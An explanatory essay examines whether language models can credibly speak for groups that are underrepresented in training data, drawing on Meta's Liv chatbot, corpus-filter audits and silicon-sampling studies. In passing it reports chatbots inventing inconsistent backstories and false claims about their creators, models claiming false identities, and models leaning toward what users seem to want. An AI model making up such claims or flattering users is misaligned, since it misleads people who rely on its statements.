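# Can a language model credibly speak for groups that are absent from its training data?

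## What it means for a model to speak for a group

A large language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. People often ask these models to answer as somebody in particular. Researchers use them in place of survey respondents, clinical teachers let students practise on them, and companies give chatbots a race and a family. Some of the people the models imitate wrote little or none of the text the models learned from, and researchers disagree about whether a model can credibly speak for them.

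One well-known case is Liv, a chatbot character that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched in 2023 with a profile describing a "proud Black queer momma of 2". Few people noticed at first. According to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*, the surviving characters had posted nothing since April 2024, though users could still chat with them. In December 2024, a Meta vice president told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as human accounts do, and people went looking for the existing ones.

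Karen Attiah, a newspaper columnist, questioned Liv on January 3, 2025 and published the exchange in The Washington Post's *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (2025). Liv's replies gave it an African American father and a white mother of Irish and Polish descent. When Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, the answer was Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's famous fried chicken and collard greens. (The mother, a few replies earlier, was the white parent.)

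Attiah then asked who had built the chatbot. It described a team of twelve: ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man. In reply to a later question, it named "Dr. Rachel Kim" as the lead creator and referred to her as "she". Attiah took the name to be Asian, but the only woman on the list was white.

Liv gave other users different biographies. It described itself to the journalist Parker Molloy as coming from an Italian American home and having picked up African American speech from its wife. It described itself to others as Ethiopian Italian. When Attiah raised the Italian American version, the chatbot generated the explanation that Dr. Kim's team had written a false backstory and supplied tools for guessing a user's background from their wording.

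Meta took the profile down the same day. In a statement reported in NBC News' *Meta shuts down AI character accounts on Facebook, Instagram after outcry* (2025), Meta called the accounts an early experiment "managed by humans" and blamed the removal on a bug that kept some people from blocking them. The company did not address the chatbot's claims about its makers, and NBC reported that it was unclear whether Rachel Kim existed. Meta had disclosed that Liv was a machine. According to CNN's *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (2025), the profile carried the label "AI managed by Meta".

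### Why a chatbot's account of its makers is not evidence

The way a language model produces replies gives reason to doubt that the reply about the twelve-person team was a confession, although *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025) reported it more or less that way. At each step, the model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is to follow the conversation so far, picks one and adds it. This procedure does not include looking up a staff list. A reply can be right about the developers by more than luck only if the fact was in the text the model learned from, or in the instructions or other material it is given along with the conversation.

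When Attiah asked about the team's diversity, the conversation already contained a reply that Liv's creators "lacked diverse references". Plenty of published text also describes technology teams as white and male. A mostly white, mostly male team was therefore the likely answer, and it would have been just as likely if half of Meta's team had been Black. Since the answer was about as likely to appear if it was false as if it was true, it should not change anyone's opinion about who was on the team.

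Attiah warned her readers not to take the replies as fact. In NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'*, she added that the answer about the makers had "an element of truth" about how the industry works. These statements are consistent because the evidence about who works in technology comes from elsewhere, and it would be just as strong if Liv had named twelve Black women. The same applies to the chatbot's last story, which Attiah received because she still had the chat open after the profile vanished. As she recalled it, the reply attributed the deletion to her criticism. That may be nearer the truth than the bug explanation, but there is no sign that the model had access to Meta's reasons.

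Accounts of the origin of a second Meta character, "Grandpa Brian", also conflicted. GZERO Media's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this* traces the character to interviews with retirees at a New York nonprofit. In the exchanges that Ma reported, Brian was first described as an amalgam of a real man and 99 other people, then as an entirely fictional biography created by an Indian American developer and an African American consultant. Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, also generated several conflicting reasons for its suspension from X in 2025. VICE's *Elon Musk's Grok Got Suspended on Twitter X* quotes Musk as saying that Grok "doesn't actually know". Molloy, to whom Liv had described itself as Italian American, later argued in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026) that reporters who print a chatbot's output as a company's statement let the company avoid answering.

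*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested how well 16 models identify themselves by hiding questions about a model's name, its developer and the developer's country inside stories, hypotheticals and pictures. The share of conversations in which a model flatly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. These prompts were designed to trip the models up, and models do better on plainer questions. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering) named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. That result gives only limited reassurance about Liv, because a developer has an obvious reason to teach a model whose product it is, and much less reason to teach it the race of each engineer.

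So Liv's replies cannot establish who made it. The case still raises three questions that do not depend on believing the chatbot: where its voice came from, how good that voice was, and whether it would have mattered if Black queer women had built it.

### Where the voice comes from

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a *training corpus*, a very large collection of text. Predicting a nurse's forum post and a teenager's diary takes some grasp of how nurses and teenagers write, so the model learns to continue text in many voices. *Post-training* comes next. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of methods (example conversations, human ratings, written principles) that teach the model to play one particular character, the helpful assistant.

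How post-training affects the other voices is partly conjecture. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a "persona selection model", in which the model first learns to simulate many people and characters, and post-training then selects and refines one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents the assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, with whatever values those fragments had. Some evidence suggests that the raw material for the assistant predates post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the same role-played answers through Gemma 2 27B before and after its post-training, and found that its characters differed along nearly identical main dimensions in both versions.

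A *persona prompt* is an instruction to answer as a person of a stated kind. It does not retrain the model and only changes the text that the model continues. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, used a persona prompt that gave an income level, race, gender and age, but no personality traits, and had three models fill in personality questionnaires. All three portrayed Asian men as more submissive than otherwise identical white men. The models differed on aggression. Ministral-14B scored Indigenous men 32.5 points above white men on a scale from 29 to 145, while GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference. Changing only the race in a prompt can therefore change the personality a model portrays, and how it changes depends on the model's training.

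Liv's prompt is unknown. In its reply on the subject, the chatbot named Gloria Pritchett, a straight Latina character from the sitcom *Modern Family*, but that reply is no more reliable than the one about Dr. Kim. A model can also drift out of character. Lu and colleagues found that pressing a model to reflect on its own workings reliably moved it away from its default assistant character. They tested three openly available models, not the one behind Liv, but many of Attiah's questions were of this sort and may have helped make Liv's story inconsistent.

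### Speaking about, speaking as, speaking for

A chatbot that explains what Kwanzaa is and who celebrates it speaks *about* a group. Its explanation should meet the same standard as an encyclopedia entry.

A model speaks *as* a member of a group when it answers in the first person. *Can AI Have a Personality?* (2025) describes a chatbot that plays Monae Jackson, a 28-year-old biracial trans woman, so that clinicians can practise voice therapy with a simulated client. The developers based its persona prompt on a detailed interview, so the prompt contains far more detail than a line of demographics.

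A model speaks *for* a group when somebody uses its answers in place of the group's own. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) addresses this use. A firm that wants to know what blind customers think of a product can prompt a model a hundred times to answer as a blind person and tabulate the results without talking to any blind people.

The words might be the same in the last two cases. Monae Jackson's lines are practice material in a classroom, but they would become testimony if a clinic used them to decide what trans clients want. Liv was built to speak as a Black queer mother, but its replies also offered the prospect of "supporting queer Black community via authentic representation", which comes close to speaking for that community.

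### Four degrees of absence

"Absent from the training data" covers several situations, and they leave a model with very different material.

1. The corpus has no text by the group and none about it. Real examples are hard to give, because naming a group in print begins to end this kind of absence. Imagine a hamlet whose people speak an unwritten language and whom no traveller or census taker has ever described. A model could work only by analogy from other people.

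2. The corpus has text about the group and none by it. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal and turn visitors away, are an example. Anthropologists and journalists have written about them, and they have published nothing themselves, so every sentence a model could learn from is an outsider's.

3. Members wrote, but their text is rare in the corpus or filters removed it. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak, in 12 public corpora. In one widely used corpus it made up 0.007% of documents, and the highest share they found was 0.18%. Developers run automatic filters to keep "quality" text, and 13 of the 16 that the researchers tested were likelier to discard African American Language than white mainstream English. What survives is not all genuine, either. Among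 texts in the C4 corpus that did show features of the dialect, native speakers judged about half unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from corporate social media accounts putting it on.

4. Members' text is in the corpus, but nothing marks it as theirs. A blind man who reviews a hotel seldom mentions that he is blind. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that training text rarely comes with its author's identity attached, and that text which names a group is more often about the group than from it. A model with a thousand blind people's reviews in its corpus may still have learned what "a blind person" sounds like from the sighted.

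Liv is a case of both rare text and unmarked text. Black queer mothers write a great deal, but some of it is in a dialect that filters tend to remove, and much of the rest gives no sign of who wrote it. A model can most easily connect the words "Black", "queer" and "momma" with text that uses those words, whoever wrote it. That would explain why Liv sounded like a greeting card to Attiah. This is an inference, because Meta has not said what Liv learned from, and Deas and colleagues note that the corpus behind Meta's Llama-3 models is closed to researchers.

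### Three things "credibly" can mean

A speaker for a group can be called credible in three senses. The first is *fidelity*, which means that the speaker's answers match what members say, in content and in range. The second is *authority to speak*, which depends on members having authorised the speaker and being able to correct or dismiss them. The third is that an audience believes the speaker. A speaker can be credible in any one of these senses without the others.

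Suppose a model's answers as a deaf teenager match, point for point, a large survey of deaf teenagers that has not been released. If no deaf person asked for the answers and readers dismiss them because they are labeled as AI, the model has fidelity alone. A delegate whom a fishing village elected years ago and never recalled has authority alone if he no longer knows what the villagers think and the ministry he lobbies has stopped listening to him.

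People may believe a model's portrayal of a group without evidence that it is accurate. Wang, Shi and colleagues interviewed 12 users of companion chatbots, who each picked a race for a companion and tried two versions without knowing which was which. One version was told to play that race and bring it up, and the other was told to have no race and imply none. Most users preferred the companion with no race, and some felt that it played the race they had picked better, even though it had been told not to play one. The sample was small, and the study did not measure how accurate either portrayal was, so the companion that never mentioned race may by accident have been closer to how people talk.

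Liv did badly on all three counts. Attiah found the voice false, though this is one informed reader's judgment and not a measurement, and she did not believe the story. There is no sign that any group of Black queer women had authorised Liv, and the bug stopped some users from blocking it.

The main positions on absent groups involve different senses of "speak for." On one view, a model can speak only with the voices in its training data. On another, it can represent people even with little training data about them. These two views disagree about how accurately a model can represent absent groups, and experiments can provide evidence about which is right. On a third view, even an accurate model lacks the right to speak for a group, and a better accuracy score would not answer that objection.

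## The view that a model can only speak with the voices in its training data

The argument for this view starts from the fact that a language model learns from text people wrote. If nobody in a group wrote any of that text, whatever the model produces in the group's name must come from what other people wrote.

The best-known version of the argument is a few years old. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models were getting too big. The makeup of the training text was one of their worries, next to energy use and misdirected research. A controversy surrounded the paper before its final version came out, and Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, expected the controversy to make it very widely read. Applied to absent groups, the argument runs like this:

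1. A language model learns from text alone. Its training task is to predict pieces of text from the text around them.
2. What the model produces afterwards is a recombination of what it learned from. Bender and colleagues describe this as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms".
3. The people who wrote the training text are not a cross-section of humanity. At each step, from getting online to getting past a filter, people with dominant views are likelier to stay in.
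4. So when a model answers for a group whose members wrote none of the text, it recombines what outsiders wrote, and the voice is theirs.

The paper contains every step of this argument except the last. Its broader conclusion is that people who accept web text as representative of humanity risk entrenching the views that already dominate.

Bender and colleagues would also object to the word "voice". They argue that a model has no intention to communicate, so any meaning in its output comes from readers. They call it a "stochastic parrot" because it puts words together by probability, without reference to what they mean. People still dispute that claim, but the argument about absent groups doesn't depend on it, because even a model that understood every word of its corpus would be limited to what the corpus contains.

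Bender (2026) keeps to this position in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a February lecture that describes a model's only input as form, meaning strings of text without the world they refer to. Bender also argues that a dataset is not representative just because it is huge or supposedly uncurated, since somebody always decided where and how to collect text and what to filter out. Aeon's *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge* (2025) extends the complaint to knowledge that people seldom write down, such as oral traditions and practical skills. If a group passes on most of what it knows by talking and doing, its members can post online every day and still leave most of that knowledge out of the corpus.

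### What training rewards

Developers train a model on one small task, which it repeats an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and computes probabilities for the next token, just as it does when it writes a reply. Training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the original text. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for a probability of one half, and very large for a probability near zero. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability.

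A sentence counts the same during training whoever wrote it, so a group's influence on the model depends on how much of its text is in the training data and how easily the model can distinguish that text from everyone else's.

An invented example shows how much it matters to distinguish a group's own texts from outsiders' texts about it. A corpus holds 1,000 texts that each give a fishing village's opinion on a plan to close its fishery. Outsiders wrote 950 of them, and 80% of these say the villagers favor the closure. Villagers wrote the other 50, and only 30% of these favor it. In total, 775 texts (760 plus 15) present the villagers as in favor, so a model that matches the corpus gives that opinion 77.5% of the time. Without the villagers' texts, the figure would be 80%, a difference of 2.5 points that nobody would notice.

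A prompt can do much better if it contains a good cue, meaning wording that is more common in the villagers' texts than in other people's. For example, a prompt might use a local word for the fish, with villagers having written 60% of the texts containing it. If the word isn't associated with either opinion, the model outputs X in 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50% of cases. In general, if villagers wrote a fraction *m* of the texts that resemble the prompt, the model outputs X with probability 0.8 − 0.5*m*.

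| What the model has to go on | Villagers' share of the matching texts | How often it outputs X |
|---|---|---|
| No text by villagers | 0% | 80% |
| A cue twice as common in outsiders' texts | 2.6% | 78.7% |
| No cue | 5% | 77.5% |
| A cue that raises the villagers' share to 60% | 60% | 50% |
| A cue that only villagers use | 100% | 30% |

Good cues are hard to come by. To raise the villagers' share from 5% to 60%, the word has to be 28.5 times as common in their texts as in outsiders' texts. It could, for instance, appear in 57% of what villagers wrote and 2% of what outsiders wrote. A local word for a fish might manage that. The name of the village probably won't, because outsiders need the name to write about the place and villagers can mostly just say "here". So a persona prompt that names the group may be a cue to outsiders' text, and may move the answer slightly further from the villagers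 than no cue at all. (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared models with real members and real outsiders to see whether something like this happens.)

It would be easy to conclude that training erases minority views, and the mathematics doesn't support that. Suppose a fraction *p* of the texts continue with X, and the model gives X the probability *q*. Treating the choice between X and its alternative as a single prediction, the average penalty is

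−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. In the example, a model that gives X its true share of 77.5% pays about 0.53 on average. A model that all but drops the minority view, and gives X 99%, pays about 1.04. The objective therefore penalizes a model for erasing a view that is present in the corpus, and penalizes it heavily.

Two things weaken this protection. First, the objective offers little reward for learning *whose* view is whose. A model that could perfectly separate villagers' texts from outsiders' texts would lower its average penalty only from 0.533 to 0.506, so a model with little spare capacity may never learn the difference. Second, the protection applies to the model's probabilities, not to the answers produced from them. A system that always picks the likeliest continuation will output X every time, even if its probabilities are exactly right.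 Post-training can also change the shares. If a minority view that was in the corpus never appears in a chatbot's answers, the cause is more likely to be output selection or post-training than the prediction task.

### Who is missing from the corpus

Many people write little or nothing that could end up in training data. In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) report that English is the first language of about 5% of the world's population but made up 44.9% of internet content and 93% of the training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no official writing system. In many former colonies, courts, schools and aid programs still use English or French, so people who speak another language at home have few occasions to write it. Men, city dwellers and people with more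 money and schooling are also more likely to have internet access.

A more mundane obstacle is that people who can't type their language on a phone won't produce much text in it to collect. According to Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, over 6,000 living languages lack support across mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications.

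Millions of people in Benin and neighboring countries speak Fon. Bonaventure Dossou, whose mother is one of them, learned that a popular AI model had described Fon as "a fictional language", and *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* reports getting the same result. It would be odd to trust a model to speak for Fon speakers when it gets such a basic fact about them wrong.

Bender and colleagues describe several ways that people who get online and write in English can still be missing or underrepresented in training data. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, an earlier model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Women and girls made up between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. A researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death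 threats but not the accounts that sent them. Some older adults in the US and UK prefer to discuss ageism on their own blogs, but few other sites link to those blogs, so a crawler (a program that collects pages by following links) is less likely to find them.

Developers then filter the text they collect, because most of the web is boilerplate, spam, pornography or other material not worth learning from. These filters have side effects. One widely used corpus, C4, excludes any page that contains a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues noted that the list includes "twink", a word that gay men use about each other, and that such a filter must reduce the amount of writing by LGBTQ people about themselves.

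Other filters score a page by how closely it resembles text that developers already consider good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, a simple classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular news pages from a random sample of the web. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which share a genre but come from different neighborhoods.

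Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores, but each effect was modest. A school's average score was one percentage point higher if home values in its area were twice as high, or if the urban share of its county's population was 14 points higher. Together, the school and neighborhood features explained about 14% of the differences in scores between schools. Citing the study as proof that the filter threw out poor children's writing overstates its findings, though the effects add up for a school that is poor, small and rural.

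An article's topic mattered far more. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. In the same analysis, pieces that contained "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower than pieces that didn't. People who speak as members of a group usually write in the first person, while outsiders describing the group usually don't. The filter therefore tends to give slightly lower scores to the kind of text that a model would need in order to give an insider's account. Gururangan and colleagues also found no difference between the filter's scores for news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and its scores for sites that they rate as unreliable.

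Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, looked at the web more widely. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about me" or "about us" page, used that page to infer the site's topic, geographic origin and owner's occupation, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. One filter, a set of rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, removed 47% of the pages in a cluster about women's fashion and 19% of those in a cluster about law. Among individuals, it removed 42% of the pages of jewelry designers and 16% of those of counsellors. Removal rates varied much less between world regions, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Not every removal was a loss, because some of the fashion pages were little more than product lists and pictures.

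The language filters treat each page as if it were in one language, so they can discard English writing from places where people mix English with other languages. Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender, which people seldom state on such pages, so the study doesn't show how the filters handle a Black woman's blog compared with a white man's.

### One dialect in twelve corpora

In the most thorough audit of a single group's language, Deas and colleagues found African American Language in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in general-purpose corpora. They used a classifier that estimates from a text's wording how likely it is to be in the dialect. They ran it on the full text of most of the 12 corpora and on samples of the largest ones. The highest share came from RedPajama-v2, which had been filtered relatively little. The lowest share overall, 0.0009%, came from FineWeb-Edu, which keeps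 only educational pages and was included as a baseline.

They also counted documents in C4 with and without its list of forbidden words. By those counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents and about 37% of those that the classifier had assigned to African American Language. Dropping the verb "to be", as in "he running", was the most common feature of the dialect before filtering, but it was far less common in the documents that remained.

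A text can contain features of a dialect without being a fair sample of it, so counting such texts is easier than judging how well they represent the dialect. Three native speakers, all with some training in linguistics, read 1,054 texts from C4 and judged whether each was written by a human and had recognizable features of the dialect. For texts that met both criteria, they also judged whether the writer was likely to be a native speaker.

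They first found that the classifier is not very good. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which it gave a probability of 50 to 60%, but in just 23% of those to which it gave over 90%. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and rappers' names. So the tiny percentages above, if anything, overstate the share of whole documents in the dialect, although the classifier may also have missed passages in documents mostly in standard English.

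As the first section mentioned, the readers thought about half of the texts that did have the features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of that half (70%) did not look human-written to them. C4 is older than ChatGPT, so this must have been earlier spam and machine output. Much of the rest was imitation, such as a company's post telling its followers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the documents that the classifier picked out of C4 shared runs of eight tokens with published hip hop lyrics, and the real figure is probably higher, since no database of lyrics is complete. Lyrics are genuine, but few people talk the way rappers rap, and nothing in the training data marks a text as a song.

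Deas and colleagues also report that the readers considered 28.9% of the texts in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, and thought 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. These two figures are weak evidence. The three readers agreed well on whether a text was by a native speaker, but they agreed on whether it reinforced stereotypes no more than chance would predict. Their disagreement does show that three speakers of one dialect, with similar training, can differ about what misrepresents it.

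As the first section reported, most of the 16 filters in the study disfavored the dialect. In a second test, the researchers ran the filters on tweets, lyrics and transcripts of recorded conversations, all in the dialect, and 11 of the 16 gave the conversations the best scores. That is encouraging because a model would need everyday speech most, but hardly anybody puts transcripts of it on the web. Deas and colleagues therefore suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters do. Even with every filter switched off, a model could still learn the dialect mainly from songs, tweets and advertisements.

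All of this concerns corpora that researchers can inspect. The companies behind the most widely used models don't publish theirs, which may be better or worse.

### When machines write the missing text

A group's own writing can also become a smaller share of the corpus when outsiders publish machine-translated text in its language. Greenlandic, an official language with about 60,000 speakers, had its own Wikipedia until 2025. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, drawing on a 2025 investigation in MIT Technology Review, reports that people who did not speak the language used machine translation to produce much of this edition. The text contained some grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd statements. When Kenneth Wehr set out to save the site, he found that many pages would not pass as Greenlandic to anyone who could read it.

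On September 12, 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the decision, which gives the reasons. Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation software had produced the first nonsense text, and newer tools such as Google Translate had added more. The only active administrator, an academic expert on the language, had been deleting it by hand. The committee concluded that the site might harm the language, and noted that people in Greenland seemed to have a low opinion of the site.

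Developers treat Wikipedia as an example of good writing, as the GPT-3 filter shows. Fake Greenlandic on Wikipedia is therefore more likely to get into a training corpus than real Greenlandic on a Facebook page, and a model that learns from it will produce more fake Greenlandic for people to use on new pages. Bender and colleagues described this loop in 2021, in which people publish a model's output and later models learn from it. It is not known how much the Greenlandic pages damaged any particular model.

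In the fishing village example, suppose somebody publishes 1,000 machine-written texts about the villagers' opinion and they all end up in the next corpus. If the model matches its own corpus exactly, 775 of those texts express X and the overall share stays at 77.5%. But the villagers' part of the corpus falls from 5% to 2.5%, and if the machine texts copy the local word for the fish, that word becomes a much less useful cue. If the model always picks the likeliest answer, all 1,000 texts express X and the overall share rises to almost 89%. The Greenlandic case is worse than either, because the machine text didn't accurately reflect what outsiders had written. Very few speakers were writing, so there was also little genuine text to outweigh it.

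### How far the argument reaches

The audits establish that some groups wrote very little of the text in the corpora that researchers can inspect, and that filters often reduce their share further. None of the audits tested whether a model answers wrongly for these groups. Even if a group wrote none of the training text, it would take a separate argument to show that a model can't speak for them.

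The claim that a model can only speak with the voices in its training data is true if it means that everything the model produces depends on that data. The same is true of a historian who writes about medieval peasants from their landlords' records, and we don't conclude that the historian must be wrong about the peasants. But this dependence doesn't mean that a model can't be right about anything a group didn't write down. A model can correctly add two long numbers whose sum appears nowhere in its training data, because it has learned something about addition from other sums.

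Outsiders' texts contain more than outsiders' opinions. The village example ignored this by treating each text as a vote for or against X, and a model that only counts votes will output X 80% of the time when the villagers have written nothing. But outsiders will also have published facts, such as catch figures and the number of households that live off the fishery. A reporter may have quoted a few villagers, or a ministry may have summarized their objections before overruling them. A careful reader could work out from this material that most villagers probably oppose the closure, even without reading anything they wrote.

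A weakness of this reply is that the training objective rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, whether or not that text is true. In a corpus full of outsiders' writing, X usually follows the words "the villagers want". Even a model that had correctly inferred the villagers' real opinion would get the lowest penalty by giving X a high probability after those words. So training pulls a model toward the common answer even when it has everything it needs for the right one. I think this is a better argument for the view than the parrot comparison, because it doesn't require denying that models can draw inferences.

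It is also a weaker conclusion than the one in the numbered argument above. A tendency can be corrected. Post-training might teach a model to give its best estimate of what villagers think instead of the usual line about them, and a prompt that supplies the catch figures and asks for reasoning might do it too. A prompt can even include what the villagers themselves said last week, in which case the model has their words to go on and their absence from the corpus matters less. None of this contradicts Bender and colleagues, who wanted developers to seek out communities that the web underrepresents, and who suggested oral histories as a precedent. (More text is not automatically welcome. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting a community's language without its consent can expose people's private lives, and they cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that did *not*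 answer in the dialect.)

Inference also requires enough information, and Bender recommends asking whether any AI product's input contains enough to produce an accurate output. For the village, that depends on the question. Outsiders' records may be enough to predict how people who live by fishing will feel about a fishing ban. They are unlikely to reveal which families stopped speaking to each other over it, or what the villagers find funny about the ministry's inspector. If nobody wrote such things down, and nothing else in the corpus implies them, a model can only guess, and its guess will be as fluent as the rest of its writing.

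The view is therefore strongest for groups like the Sentinelese, whom outsiders know little about and nobody can ask. It is weakest when outsiders have recorded a great deal about a group and people's circumstances mostly determine their answers to the question. For cases in between, the premises aren't enough to predict how large the errors will be, but comparing a model's accuracy across countries with more and less text can begin to measure them.

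## The view that a model can represent people it has read little about

Demographers routinely estimate opinions in places where nobody has run a poll. They use polls from elsewhere to work out how opinions vary with circumstances such as work, age and religion, then apply those patterns to the circumstances of the people they are interested in. On this view, a language model can do something similar, because its training data describes the circumstances and opinions of a great many people. It could then predict the opinions of a group that is absent from the data, provided the group's members resemble people who are in it.

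### How the inference works

Take the fishing village from the previous section again. Only 30% of the villagers' own texts favored closing the fishery, but 80% of outsiders' texts said that the villagers wanted it closed. Suppose the corpus now contains nothing by the villagers but does cover closures in other places. There, 20% of the households that lived off fishing favored the closure, as did 70% of other households. If a ministry's records show that 80% of the village's households live off fishing, the estimate for the village is

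0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%.

That is the right answer, even though most of the texts about the villagers' opinion are wrong. In general,

P(V) = Σ P(V | b) P(b),

where V is the opinion, b is a set of circumstances, and the sum runs over all the circumstances found in the group. P(b) is the share of members who live in those circumstances, and P(V | b) is how common the opinion is among such people. Neither number has to come from the group itself.

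P(V | b) is the weak point because it is estimated from data on other people. Suppose the village has an unwritten custom of resting its fishing grounds every few years, and 60% of its fishing households therefore favor the closure. The true figure is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 70% = 62%, but the estimate is still 30%. Better reasoning wouldn't help, since nothing in the corpus gives a reason to expect the difference. Human demographers have the same problem and usually solve it by sending someone to collect data in the village.

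### Algorithmic fidelity

The best-known evidence that models can do this for real populations comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, who tested GPT-3 on American politics. Most discussions of bias in language models treated it as a single slant. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had many slants, each matching a different kind of person, and that the right prompt could select among them. They defined *algorithmic fidelity* as how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. Before social scientists use a model this way, they wanted repeated evidence that it meets four criteria:

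1. *Social science Turing test.* People can't distinguish the model's answers from human ones.
2. *Backward continuity.* People who read an answer can infer key facts about the person that the prompt described.
3. *Forward continuity.* The answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
4. *Pattern correspondence.* The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as comparable human data.

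Their method, *silicon sampling*, begins with the participants in a real survey. The researchers turn each participant's record into a short first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and have the model continue it with an answer. In the formula above, P(b) then comes from the survey and P(V | b) from the model. Taking P(b) from the survey corrects for a corpus with too much writing by young men and too little by old women, but not for a model's mistakes about what old women think. Argyle and colleagues say that the method works only as long as the model gets each group's views right, which is in doubt for a group absent from the training data.

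In the first experiment, GPT-3 and human participants each listed four words to describe Democrats and Republicans. Other people then guessed whether a human or a computer had written each list. They attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to humans. They also guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's.

The second experiment compared GPT-3's choice of presidential candidate with the votes that survey participants reported. The two agreed 85% of the time for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, although GPT-3's corpus ended in 2019. But the backstories included the person's party and ideology, which nearly give the answer away for most Americans. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans in all three years. For independents who leaned toward neither party it was 59%, 62% and 53%, where a coin toss would get about 50%. (Argyle and colleagues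 point out that political scientists find these voters hard to predict too.)

In the third experiment, GPT-3 received a participant's answers to eleven questions and supplied the twelfth. Across many pairs of questions, answers were associated about as strongly as in the human data, with an average difference of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results were impressive for a model from 2020, but they are weak evidence about absent groups, because few groups appear in more English text than American partisans do. The criteria also don't all measure fidelity. A general panel judged the word lists, so the first criterion measures whether an audience believes the answers. A caricature could easily meet the second criterion, because it makes it obvious who is supposed to be talking. Only pattern correspondence compares the answers with the group's own, and nobody can check it for a group that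 has never answered a survey. Researchers would have to assume the model's fidelity to that group from its success with others.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), a later re-examination, raises doubts about how much the backstories contributed. It tested many ways of setting up a silicon sample against a demanding standard, which was how well one half of the human data predicts correlations in the other half. Silicon samples often did as well as the human half or better, but the setups that most often beat it used little or no demographic information. The models may therefore have learned how Americans' opinions fit together in general, which is different from learning how groups differ.

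### The case for simulation

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers can already use simulated people for pilot studies and exploring ideas, and that better methods and models may soon justify more uses. Part of their evidence is a test by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. After an adjustment for measurement error, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured effects. This was somewhat better than the 0.84 that laypeople reached, though their score suggests that common sense could match much of the model's accuracy.

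Anthis and colleagues name five problems with using language models to simulate people. Models' answers vary too little, contain systematic errors about particular groups, and lean toward what the user seems to want. Models may also reach the right answer by a process unlike a human one, and their accuracy may not extend to unfamiliar questions and populations. This last problem partly covers underrepresented groups, and Anthis and colleagues report that accuracy was substantially lower for particular groups than for whole populations. Advocates of simulation therefore agree that these groups are hard to simulate. They disagree with Bender and others about whether this will always be so, and think testing will settle the question better than theoretical arguments about what language models are.

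Two of their suggestions address problems from the previous section. Because a demographic label might steer a model toward text *about* a group, they prefer prompts that describe a person in detail. They also suggest asking the model to predict, as an outside expert, how people will answer, instead of telling it to play one of them. In the village example, asking for a forecast would make the catch figures relevant. They think the advantage of prediction over role-play will probably grow as developers train models more heavily to be assistants.

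Newer results are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a consumer research method that reproduced people's ranking of 57 personal-care products about 90% as reliably as people reproduce their own. It also cites a review of 25 studies, some of which found good fidelity while others found distorted portrayals of groups and errors across cultures.

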